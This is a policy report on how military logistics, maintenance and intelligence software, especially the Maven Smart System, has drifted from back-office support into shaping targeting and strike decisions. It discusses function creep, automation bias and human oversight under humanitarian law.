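# How military back-office AI comes to shape decisions to use force

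## What separates office software, decision support and an autonomous weapon?

Back-office AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that a military buys for support work such as supply, maintenance, personnel, paperwork, sorting intelligence and drafting plans. It might forecast when a helicopter will need a new part, translate intercepted radio calls, or turn a general's outline into a draft order. Autonomous weapon systems, at the other extreme, attack targets without a person choosing each one, and governments have debated them for years at the United Nations in Geneva. Between the two is a large class of software whose output a person reads before deciding what to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI along roughly these lines and warns that a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another.

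These categories are useful, but a single program can fall into more than one of them, depending on who reads its output and when. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a military gets from a general aim to a particular strike.

### The targeting cycle

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. NATO's doctrine of the same year divides the work into six phases. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) condense several such doctrines into a four-phase cycle. In practice the phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier phase.

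Phase one sets the aims. Political leaders decide what the force may do, and the commander's staff turn that into an operation plan that names the kinds of target whose loss would serve the plan. Planning software for this phase includes wargames and tools that compare courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts before a commander. In mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought meaningful AI support for this phase was probably still more aspiration than fact, though they acknowledged that wargaming tools might shape the aims indirectly.

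Much of the desk work happens in phase two, when staff find targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Analysts study the enemy as a system, pick out the sites, people and equipment that keep it running, and build a file on each. In NATO's procedure, each entry starts as a candidate, and a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether it is a valid target. A separate no-strike list covers whatever law or policy protects. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which is a formal order to attack. Intelligence software is used early in this process to sort the images and intercepts that go into the files, and some of it also proposes candidates.

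Supply and maintenance software can also affect targeting, though less obviously. The Air Force has its planners weigh available forces, sensors and weapons against the effect the commander wants, then assign them to the targets on the list. An aircraft is available only if it is fit to fly, and a bomb only if it is at the right base. A readiness forecast or stock database can therefore add or remove options for the commander, even if it contains no information about the enemy. NATO's minimum targeting staff consists of intelligence, operations and legal officers, but logistics and plans officers may join them.

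In the third phase, execution, crews find and attack the target, while software may track its movements or indicate which weapon is available and suitable. NATO uses what it calls dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for the scheduled plan, normally within the current 24 hours. There may be little information on such a target, so the people involved have less independent information to check the software's output against.

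In phase four, the staff assess the result of the attack. Software can help them estimate the damage, and they use the estimate to recommend a second attack or to take the target off the list, so it affects the next cycle. If the software mistakes a wrecked radar for a working one, the radar may stay on the list.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do what is feasible to verify targets and avoid or at least reduce incidental harm.

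The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that these duties fall on people and that, while a machine may carry out technical tasks, a human must determine whether an attack is lawful.

### Software that describes, predicts or recommends

A decision support system is a computer tool that gives information to someone making a decision. These tools date from the 1970s, and the older ones follow rules that a programmer wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer from the same inputs. An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) uses AI to describe, predict or recommend, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Today, these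 systems mostly use methods that learn patterns from large amounts of data.

A system that describes filters and flags what is already in the data. The company Primer, for example, markets a tool that takes intercepted audio, removes music and interference, translates the Russian speech and reduces it to a few bullet points. A system that predicts might forecast where enemy troops will move next. A system that recommends proposes an action, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did when it scored people on their phone records, social media connections and changes of address, and flagged the highest scorers for possible attack. One system may do any or all of these things. Wood and colleagues caution that a tool that summarises intelligence and a tool that nominates targets can make the same mistake, and that the second tool's mistake is graver only because of how its output is used.

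Back-office AI and AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) overlap, because "back-office" describes what the software was bought for and "decision support" describes what it does. Nadibaidze and colleagues include decisions about maintenance, logistics, personnel and the use of force in military decision-making. A parts forecast that a mechanic consults therefore supports a decision, though not one about using force. The researchers use the term "decision support" because it is common, but they distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the person's judgement.

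### Autonomous weapons and the blurred line

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, although an operator may watch it and may be able to stop it. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile that people stored in advance. This does not require AI, and some classifications include landmines.

Blanchard and Bruun draw two distinctions between autonomous weapons and AI decision support systems (AI-DSS). Autonomous weapons act only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas AI-DSS can be used throughout it. The human decision also comes at a different point. A person who activates an autonomous weapon has made a general decision, such as to attack a certain type of radar within a certain area, and the weapon selects the specific targets. With an AI-DSS, the user decides on the specific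 target. So if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

Blanchard and Bruun concede that the distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon, though clear on paper, does not always hold in use. In manual mode, the American Patriot missile system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. The same hardware can therefore fall into either category, depending on the setting, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day. Wood and colleagues describe something similar in Ukraine, where the manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after the link to the pilot fails. Russian jamming may therefore determine whether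 the drone remains under human control until the end of its flight. This makes it harder to apply rules that take the weapon as their starting point, such as the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, or the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The way people use decision support can also blur the line between it and an autonomous weapon. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who launches an attack based solely on the output of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). It links this danger to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which worsens under stress. In such a case, a person still makes the decision to strike but adds very little judgment of their own.

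### A test for how much the output decides

"Decision-relevant autonomy" is the degree to which a system's outputs determine a decision about force or escalation without being checked by independent human work. This is a working term, not one from law or doctrine. A system has more of this autonomy when an officer rubber-stamps its outputs than when an officer checks them carefully.

We can roughly measure how much a person's decision depends on a system's output by imagining that the system had produced other plausible outputs, while everything the person knew or could check from other sources stayed the same. The more often the decision would change, the more it depends on the output.

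"Independent" is meant strictly. A second screen that draws on the same model adds nothing to i, and the ICRC warns that when several systems feed one planning process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. A decision isn't bad merely because it changes with the output, since ignoring a sound forecast would be foolish. The most important swap replaces a right output with a wrong one. If the decision follows the error, the person either had nothing that would have exposed it or had contrary evidence and followed the machine anyway.

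Wood and colleagues describe maintenance tools that combine engine data, flight stresses and weather exposure with old repair logs. Suppose that such a tool, used to forecast demand for spare parts, raises its count of doubtful helicopters in a squadron from two to six. In peacetime the squadron orders more parts, and the tool scores zero on this test even if the ordering is fully automatic, because no decision about force depends on it. In wartime the same forecast may be used in the table of available aircraft. Planners then see four fewer helicopters, and they postpone a raid or assign the target to the artillery. That changes when the force attacks or what it attacks with, and either change can alter the risk to civilians nearby. A mechanic who opened the engine and found the part sound would undo the effect, so the score depends on whether anyone inspects the helicopters before the planners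 count them.

The US military's Project Maven began with software that labels video by drawing boxes around objects in drone footage and naming them. If the software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, an analyst studying the same footage has a fair chance of noticing, although the label may influence what they see. If they do notice, the error doesn't change the decision. If the software misses a real launcher, an analyst without time to watch all the footage looks where the boxes are, and probably nobody goes back to find the launcher. The tool's omissions can therefore affect decisions much more than its false alarms do, and a check on the false alarms alone would not reveal this.

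A ranked strike list is already a proposal to use force. If the system moves a name from three-hundredth place to third, the effect depends on how people review the list. When targeting staff build their own file on every entry, and a lawyer and a validation board review it, a bad entry has several chances to be removed, and the ranking mostly determines the order of attack. The order still matters because aircraft and time may run out before every target is struck. When the approving officer has only the name, the score and a few minutes, the strike will almost always follow the ranking. Wood and colleagues worry about this use because it lets people hand over the morally and legally weighty decision of who might live or die. In the extreme case, the system influences the choice of victim as much as an autonomous weapon would, but it is still classed as decision support because a person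 signs the approval.

### Function creep and ordinary growth

The helicopter forecast moved up this scale although nobody rewrote its code. Scholars of technology call this kind of shift function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, wrote that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change must therefore be one of kind, and it must go unnoticed while it happens. Each step looks like a small extension of the existing use, so nobody debates it, and the debate is still needed when the difference becomes clear.

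Software can gain users without changing its function. A stock-control program that spreads from one depot to fifty has many more users, but they all use it to check stock. If a headquarters starts using the program to decide which targets it has enough shells to attack that week, the program has acquired a new function, possibly without any new users or screens.

For work with contracts and budgets, it is easier to apply a slightly different definition of function creep, as the spread of a system from its original purpose to a different kind of use without a fresh decision on that use. If an army buys a repair tool, later examines it for targeting and openly approves that use, this is not function creep, even if the choice is a bad one. Making the lack of a decision part of the definition also makes the term somewhat less loaded. Koops asks why people call some expansions "function creep"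 and not "innovation", and outsiders can at least look for evidence of a decision.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that creep is normal because designers build algorithmic systems for reuse. In Kornweitz's view, talk of creep encourages the mistaken belief that a system had one fixed purpose and that somebody controlled it. The essay's main case concerns logistics. The UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics and defence company, to streamline its aid deliveries. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme maintained that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but the possibility of suspicion was enough to put the workers at risk.

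Kornweitz is surely right about general-purpose platforms, whose makers advertise their flexibility. But a military normally buys a system for a stated need, and the paperwork records a purpose against which later uses can be compared. When that need is as broad as "improving decisions", almost no later use counts as different in kind, so the definition is of little help. The counterfactual test is more useful in those cases because it requires no statement of purpose, only evidence of when a change in the system's output began to change what the force attacked.

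## How did Project Maven grow from labelling video to arranging strikes?

Project Maven began in 2017 only to find objects in drone video. By 2026 an officer using its main product could pick out a target, compare the aircraft that might attack it and order the strike, all on one screen. The name "Maven" now covers both the wider US programme, which includes the computer-vision models that label images, and the Maven Smart System (MSS), the Palantir-built platform that displays those labels alongside data from many other sources. Most of the growth in money and users has been in MSS.

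### Relief for video analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Precise figures for the backlog are not public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), illustrates the scale with a commercial example instead. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

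Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and a former head of Project Maven, described the project's original aim to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Stanley (2026) recalled in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds for tiny anomalies that might signal a threat. The project's engineers believed software could search the feeds and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

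At this stage, Maven detected and labelled objects, and an analyst still decided whether they mattered. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the early technology as detecting, tagging and tracking both objects and humans of interest.

Google was an early technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir took its place shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since. Palantir sells software that joins up data from systems that weren't designed to work together, and the project went on to do the same kind of work. Maven's new direction closely matched Palantir's business, though that doesn't prove that the change of company caused it.

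### From boxes on video to a shared map

Detection alone was not enough. Stanley told the subcommittee that the engineers' hypothesis had been "correct but insufficient". The models could search faster than any analyst, but their results went into a workflow of PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but they agree with Stanley's account of where the time went. The Maven team responded by sending engineers to work alongside military units and build tools around their routines.

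They added data fusion. Drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports produce data in different formats, and analysts had sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. MSS puts all of this data on one map. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).

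Fusion also made the screen useful to the officers who decide what to attack and with what. A box on a video mainly helps the analyst watching it, but these officers can use a map that shows enemy vehicles, friendly aircraft and civilian areas together.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for the project, which had belonged to its undersecretary for intelligence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, took over the geospatial work, including producing computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that handle text. Some duties stayed with the undersecretary's office. In 2023 the NGA's share became a program of record, with its own line in the regular budget, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive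 sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

For about four years, one agency was responsible for the quality of the labels while another office paid for the platform that used them. A commander who wanted to know how often a wrong label led to a wrong recommendation would have needed information from both. Outsiders had little chance of finding out, because all three organisations have said very little about Maven since the split.

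### Twenty people and two thousand

In 2023 and 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that prepares for rapid deployment, used MSS to run a targeting cell in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting cell is the group of staff who match targets to weapons. A time-critical cell does dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up late. An assessment quoted by CSIS concluded that roughly 20 people using MSS could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US history.

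Those figures imply a hundredfold saving in labour, which is more exact than the assessment's design can support. The assessment compares an exercise with a war fought two decades earlier, rather than two teams doing the same task with and without MSS. It therefore can't separate the effect of the software from that of better sensors, faster networks or a unit that had practised the same drill several times. The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs. The 20 people in the cell depended on engineers who trained the models and connected the data feeds, and it isn't clear that anyone counted them.

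The meaning of "performance" matters even more, but CSIS does not define it. If the assessors counted targets processed per hour, a cell could match the 2003 record while making more mistakes. Mistakes also have milder consequences in an exercise, because no civilians live near the targets.

Still, a large saving in staff is believable, and it matters even if the true ratio is ten to one. A shortage of staff used to limit how many fleeting targets a headquarters could handle. Software that removes this limit lets the same number of people arrange more strikes. It also removes some of the people who might have noticed an incorrect report while collecting and comparing reports by hand.

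### The contracts of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reported that the contract would move the Maven Smart System from prototype to production, and that the first order, for $153 million, would expand a system that then had only hundreds of licences. The Pentagon may order up to $480 million under the contract but has not promised to spend that much.

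Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the new licences were for thousands of users at five combatant commands. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or provide a service such as transport across the world. Four were the commands for the Middle East, Europe, the Indo-Pacific and North America. The fifth was Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies for the rest of the military, so a logistics headquarters was among the first customers for the production version of a targeting platform.

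The official description had also moved closer to the use of weapons. The software still supplied information, but now for a particular decision. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Army Acquires Palantir’s Maven Smart System Prototype Under $480M Deal*, the Pentagon's announcement presented MSS as a way to give officers near-real-time data for "deciding whether to generate fire missions", that is, whether to order artillery or other weapons to fire.

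A $100 million contract in September 2024 opened MSS to the Army, Air Force, Navy, Space Force and Marine Corps. According to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024), the platform would support battlefield awareness, global integration, force management, contested logistics (supplying a force while the enemy attacks its supply lines), joint fires and targeting workflows. By then, target management, the tracking of a target from its first detection through the steps that lead to an attack, was advertised alongside supply and force management under the same contract.

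In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. Officials said the increase was to prepare for future demand. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users then.

The Marine Corps was more explicit than most buyers about what it wanted. In March 2025 a deputy commandant approved an AI system for "Battle Management Command and Control" to meet an urgent request from a Marine force, according to the Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. Command and control is the military's term for directing forces, rather than informing the people who direct them. In August the Corps bought unlimited access to MSS for specified commands on the military's secret network. In September it called MSS a "foundational, data-centric command and control (C2) platform" in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence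 Office* (2025).

### The memo of March 9, 2026

On March 9, 2026, about ten days into the US war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. The NGA's part of Maven had held that status since 2023. A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan, which makes it much harder to cancel. Virginia Burger, a defence analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that MSS was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get".

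Feinberg justified the change by citing the needs of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service. He wanted to "establish AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone" of that plan. This purpose is much broader than relieving tired analysts and would cover almost any use of MSS in a headquarters.

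The four-page memo contains almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg gave the CDAO 30 days to take over oversight of MSS. He told the undersecretary for research and engineering to take over the NGA's job of authorising the system and its cloud for use. He also moved the contracts to an existing Army agreement. This is apparently the agreement Palantir won in 2025, which could be worth up to $10 billion over a decade, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). If so, the $1.3 billion ceiling will not limit spending on MSS for long.

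According to Feinberg, program-of-record status would also bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. But the Pentagon had less capacity for testing than before. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites a Brennan Center report from the same month that found Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians.

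Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former Navy officer, thinks MSS became so popular because it had so little structure, and that it would not have spread as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. The drawback, she told DefenseScoop, was that the services do not organise training and maintenance until a system has that status. The Army's schedule seems to support her point. In February 2026, when MSS already had around 50,000 users, the Army held a week of lessons for future instructors, and its senior instructors still had to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

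It is unclear whether the Pentagon completed the transition by the September deadline. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* reported that in August a Pentagon official said only that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Earlier in the year, leaders had floated a new office that would combine MSS with another system in a larger command-and-control programme. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still wrote that Feinberg had directed the transition and did not say it was complete. Later coverage on DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page reports wider Marine Corps licensing from October 1, but does not mention a completed transition.

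The delay, if there was one, did not slow adoption. By March every combatant command was using MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO has its own version, which reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on June 22. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at a conference in September that US users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and he linked the growth to the war. These figures count people with access, many of whom probably never work on targets. In May Stanley gave a total of more than 50,000 users but described only "hundreds" working on the platform at the same time.

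The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) does not divide the sum between the two systems. The Joint Fires Network combines targeting data and firing tasks from across the services so that all of them use the same information. An Air Force-led office has run it since October 2025.

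More detailed budget documents show how abrupt the increase is. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) traced the budget line that pays for MSS licences and engineering. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on it in 2025 and $240 million in 2026, and asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to MSS, which is more than the ceiling for the whole contract through 2029. The Pentagon plans to ask for at least $1.9 billion for each of the next four years. These are requests. The 2027 total probably overlaps with the $2.3 billion, so adding the two would count some money twice.

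### One target, from detection to order

Stanley demonstrated MSS in public in March 2026. Together, his demonstration and CSIS's account show how a single target moves through the interface. Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a road.

A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video, and a yellow box with a label appears around it on the user's screen. The user is responsible for checking the label. They can switch other sources of data on and off, and might look for a radar image of the same place. If they accept the label, they turn the box into a "detection" with what Stanley, in DefenseScoop's transcript, describes as "left click, right click, left click". MSS then passes the detection into a targeting workflow.

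From then on, the launcher is a target to manage. MSS has data on which aircraft and other weapons are nearby. A recommendation algorithm proposes some of them for the strike and ranks them, and the user can compare how long each would take to attack, how far it would have to travel and how much fuel it would need. The user picks one of these courses of action, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result through the surveillance feeds.

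One screen now covers much of the targeting cycle, from finding the target and choosing how to attack it to carrying out the strike and assessing the result. Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, but each transfer gave another person a reason to look at the target. A single workflow removes those pauses unless someone deliberately adds them back.

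Neither account explains at what point a lawyer, a validation board or the no-strike list could stop the launcher from moving to the next step in the targeting process. These checks may exist inside MSS or outside it. CSIS also does not name expected harm to civilians among the criteria for comparing weapons, though its list is only illustrative, and MSS does display civilian populations. The omission matters because the fastest aircraft might carry the largest bomb. If the user normally takes the top-ranked option, the ranking affects the danger to people near the launcher even when a human chose the target.

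A demonstration is good evidence of what the interface allows but much weaker evidence of how a headquarters uses it under pressure. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what MSS does. The official also disagreed with the many viewers who concluded from the video that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

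Official claims about speed need similar care. In his statement to Congress, Stanley credited the Pentagon's systems with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later with cutting the time to synchronise targeting at Central Command "from weeks to hours". Both claims could be true if they describe different tasks, but he didn't say which tasks he meant. He was also asking Congress for money. Even a well-defined figure would measure only how fast staff worked, not whether they attacked the right targets.

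### Which functions were planned from the start?

Official descriptions of Maven's aim changed from spotting threats in drone video in 2017 to informing decisions about firing by 2024. The Marine Corps bought a command-and-control platform in 2025, and in March 2026 Stanley praised the Maven Smart System (MSS) for taking a user from identifying a target to "actioning that target" in one system.

The last of these changes seems to have happened already, at least in some headquarters, though not everyone agrees. The Marine Corps bought MSS for command and control about seven months before the memo, and a user who can order a strike from the interface is doing more than sharing information. The former official, however, drew a useful distinction, telling DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and one for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". On this view,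 MSS had produced targets for people to review, and program-of-record status could in theory allow the military to start targeting directly from it.

The founders' intentions are harder to establish. The original project clearly included detecting, tagging and tracking objects, and alerting an analyst to them. Stanley describes data fusion as a lesson learned when detection alone proved disappointing. He does not say that the 2017 plan included ranking weapons, ordering strikes or assessing their results. But he was looking back from 2026 as an official defending the programme, and an account in which engineers simply followed soldiers' needs helps his case. Palantir later summarised the founding objective as "delivering flagship AI capabilities" to the department, which is broad enough to cover every function that came afterwards.

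A link to strikes may also have been foreseeable from the beginning. Stanley described the original problem as the need to identify threats "in real time". Commanders need that speed mostly when they can act on the warning, by moving troops out of danger or by attacking. Manson, who conducted more than 200 interviews for her book, told DefenseScoop that the 2026 memo concerned "things that were already happening", but she was talking about the recent expansion, so her remark doesn't settle what Cukor's team had in mind nine years earlier.

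When the Pentagon signed the production contract in May 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps had already been using MSS as a targeting tool in its exercises. So the move from labelling video to matching targets with weapons happened during the prototype years, when the platform had at most hundreds of licences and the offices in charge said little in public. The large contracts and the memo came later and involved real decisions, and the September 2024 announcement openly mentioned targeting, but by then the Pentagon was mostly deciding how widely to spread an existing use. The intentions behind these events are less clear than their order.

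Maven was supposed to relieve analysts, but later plans would remove them from some reports altogether. The NGA's Frank Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, which no human would help prepare or distribute. "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting," he added, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware.

MSS has also begun to take over back-office work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton 2026) reports that Stanley said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026) lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among its new uses. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown how badly the Pentagon needed to keep better track of its munitions. Two weeks later, he told the conference Harper covered that US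 forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and asked whether the supply chain could support that pace for months or years. If he succeeds in connecting supply data to strike planning, an officer choosing a weapon will also see how many are left.

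## How do logistics and maintenance tools come to affect combat decisions?

A maintenance forecast can change an attack by changing which aircraft planners count as available. Staff used to learn what was fit, fuelled and armed from reports that each unit compiled. Software now collects much of this information and predicts some of it.

### How the forecasts work

The US military mostly replaces parts on a fixed schedule or waits for them to break. The schedule wastes usable parts, and a breakdown can strand an aircraft on the day of a mission. Predictive maintenance aims to replace a part shortly before it would fail. The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office.

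The U.S. Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) forecasts component failures in two ways, according to the service's *PANDA* page. Some models use data on past failures to estimate how long each component tends to last. Others use an aircraft's sensor readings to estimate a component's health and detect signs of wear. Such models typically produce a probability, for example a 30 per cent chance that a pump will fail within 20 flying hours, and maintainers get an alert if it passes a threshold.

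Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alerts, because few parts are about to fail at any one time. Suppose that 5 of 100 aircraft have a failing pump. If a model catches 4 of them but also flags 10 of the 95 sound aircraft, 10 of its 14 alerts are wrong. Mechanics then carry out ten needless inspections. If headquarters counts every flagged aircraft as unavailable, it also leaves ten sound aircraft out of its plans.

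Supply forecasting is simpler in principle. The software adds expected deliveries to current stock and subtracts expected use to estimate when a unit will run short. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026), written by an Army colonel, describes Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new system for sharing data between headquarters and units. In one example, a screen warns a commander that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours and recommends where to place the fuel.

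The 18-hour figure holds only if the company keeps using fuel at its current rate. If it attacks and uses fuel 50% faster, it has only 12 hours. The forecast therefore depends on the battle plan, which should itself take the forecast into account. Briefly's *New US Army software predicts ammo and fuel needs* quotes James Craven, who runs the NGC2 programme at the defence company Anduril, as saying that planners can now have operational plans "quickly shaped off of logistics data" and then test them against simulated enemy actions. Craven is describing his own company's product, but by his account supply data shapes the plan from the start.

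### From the flight line to the strike plan

The US Air Force assigns missions to its units through air tasking orders. To write these orders, planners need to know what each base can provide, and an application called C2IMERA helps them find out. C2IMERA began to spread as a tool for managing bases and emergencies. General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, valued it for "automating the aggregation of flight-line, squadron, and wing data needed to build" tasking orders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *C2IMERA designated as the standard for two Air Force MAJCOMS*.

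During an exercise in Korea in March 2026, the Seventh Air Force tested using C2IMERA to pass this information up to its headquarters. An official quoted in *Seventh Air Force tests future C2 capabilities during Freedom Shield 26* (Porter, 2026) said that bases previously had to stop what they were doing to answer questions or write reports. Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that manages C2IMERA, also developed the KRADOS suite, which planners for the Middle East have used to prepare the master air attack plan (Volpe, *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*).

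Software that proposes attacks also takes practical limits into account. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, several teams built tools to choose what the Department of War called "the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target". Maintenance data can affect that choice by showing which systems are available. The Maven Smart System (MSS) also compares aircraft by time, distance and fuel.

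*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a later experiment in the same series, in which AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, weighing risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of aircraft. The organisers judged 97 per cent of the best tools' plans viable, against 48 per cent of the plans that people produced in about 19 minutes. These figures compare the best tools with typical human performance. The organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand. People still made the final decision, but a planner who receives a list of options within a minute has little reason to ask how each aircraft's readiness figure was produced.

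Official accounts thus show that base data go to the people who write tasking orders and that planning tools weigh fuel and availability. The link from maintenance forecasts to strike decisions is inferred. Neither the Air Force nor its auditors describe a failure probability passing automatically from PANDA into a ranking of strikes, or a real strike that changed because of a maintenance forecast. More often, a maintenance officer probably sees the alert and marks the aircraft as unavailable, and the planners see only the result. The officer's judgement is a check on the software, but it also means that the planners may not know whether the aircraft is broken or only flagged as at risk of failing.

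### An invented example

Suppose a planning tool compares two ways to strike the same target. It scores each option by multiplying the predicted chance that the aircraft will be ready by the chance that the strike would succeed if the aircraft flew. Overnight, a maintenance update lowers the predicted readiness for option A, which lowers that option's score. The example and its formula are invented, and no official account shows a military using this exact score.

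| Option | Chance of success | Readiness before update | Score before | Readiness after update | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Option B now ranks first because of a component in A's engine. But B might carry a larger warhead, which may endanger more people near the target, or it might fly from a third country, whose government must agree to the mission and may face retaliation for it. The score includes neither fact, and nobody decided that a larger warhead or another country's involvement was acceptable.

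A loses first place if its readiness falls below about 0.90, so an error of five percentage points is enough to reverse the order. A careful planner might still choose A because the scores are close and the warheads differ widely. To make that choice, the planner needs a tool that shows the warhead and the base next to the score, and enough time to look at them.

Spare aircraft reduce the effect. Suppose each option has one spare with the same readiness, and faults in the two aircraft are independent. The chance that at least one is fit rises to about 0.98 for a readiness of 0.85, and to nearly 1 for 0.95. B scores 0.83 and ranks first both before and after the update, while A falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. The forecast therefore has the most influence when a force has few spare aircraft, or when a single software fault grounds many at once.

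### PANDA and "the most reliable force package"

The Air Force says openly that it wants to use maintenance forecasts to plan missions. Its page on PANDA lists "decision advantage during mission planning" as the first benefit, ahead of savings in repair time, supply delays and cost. Planners would predict the health of weapon systems and "select/deploy the most reliable force package", meaning the group of aircraft that flies a mission together. The page gives no example of anyone doing so.

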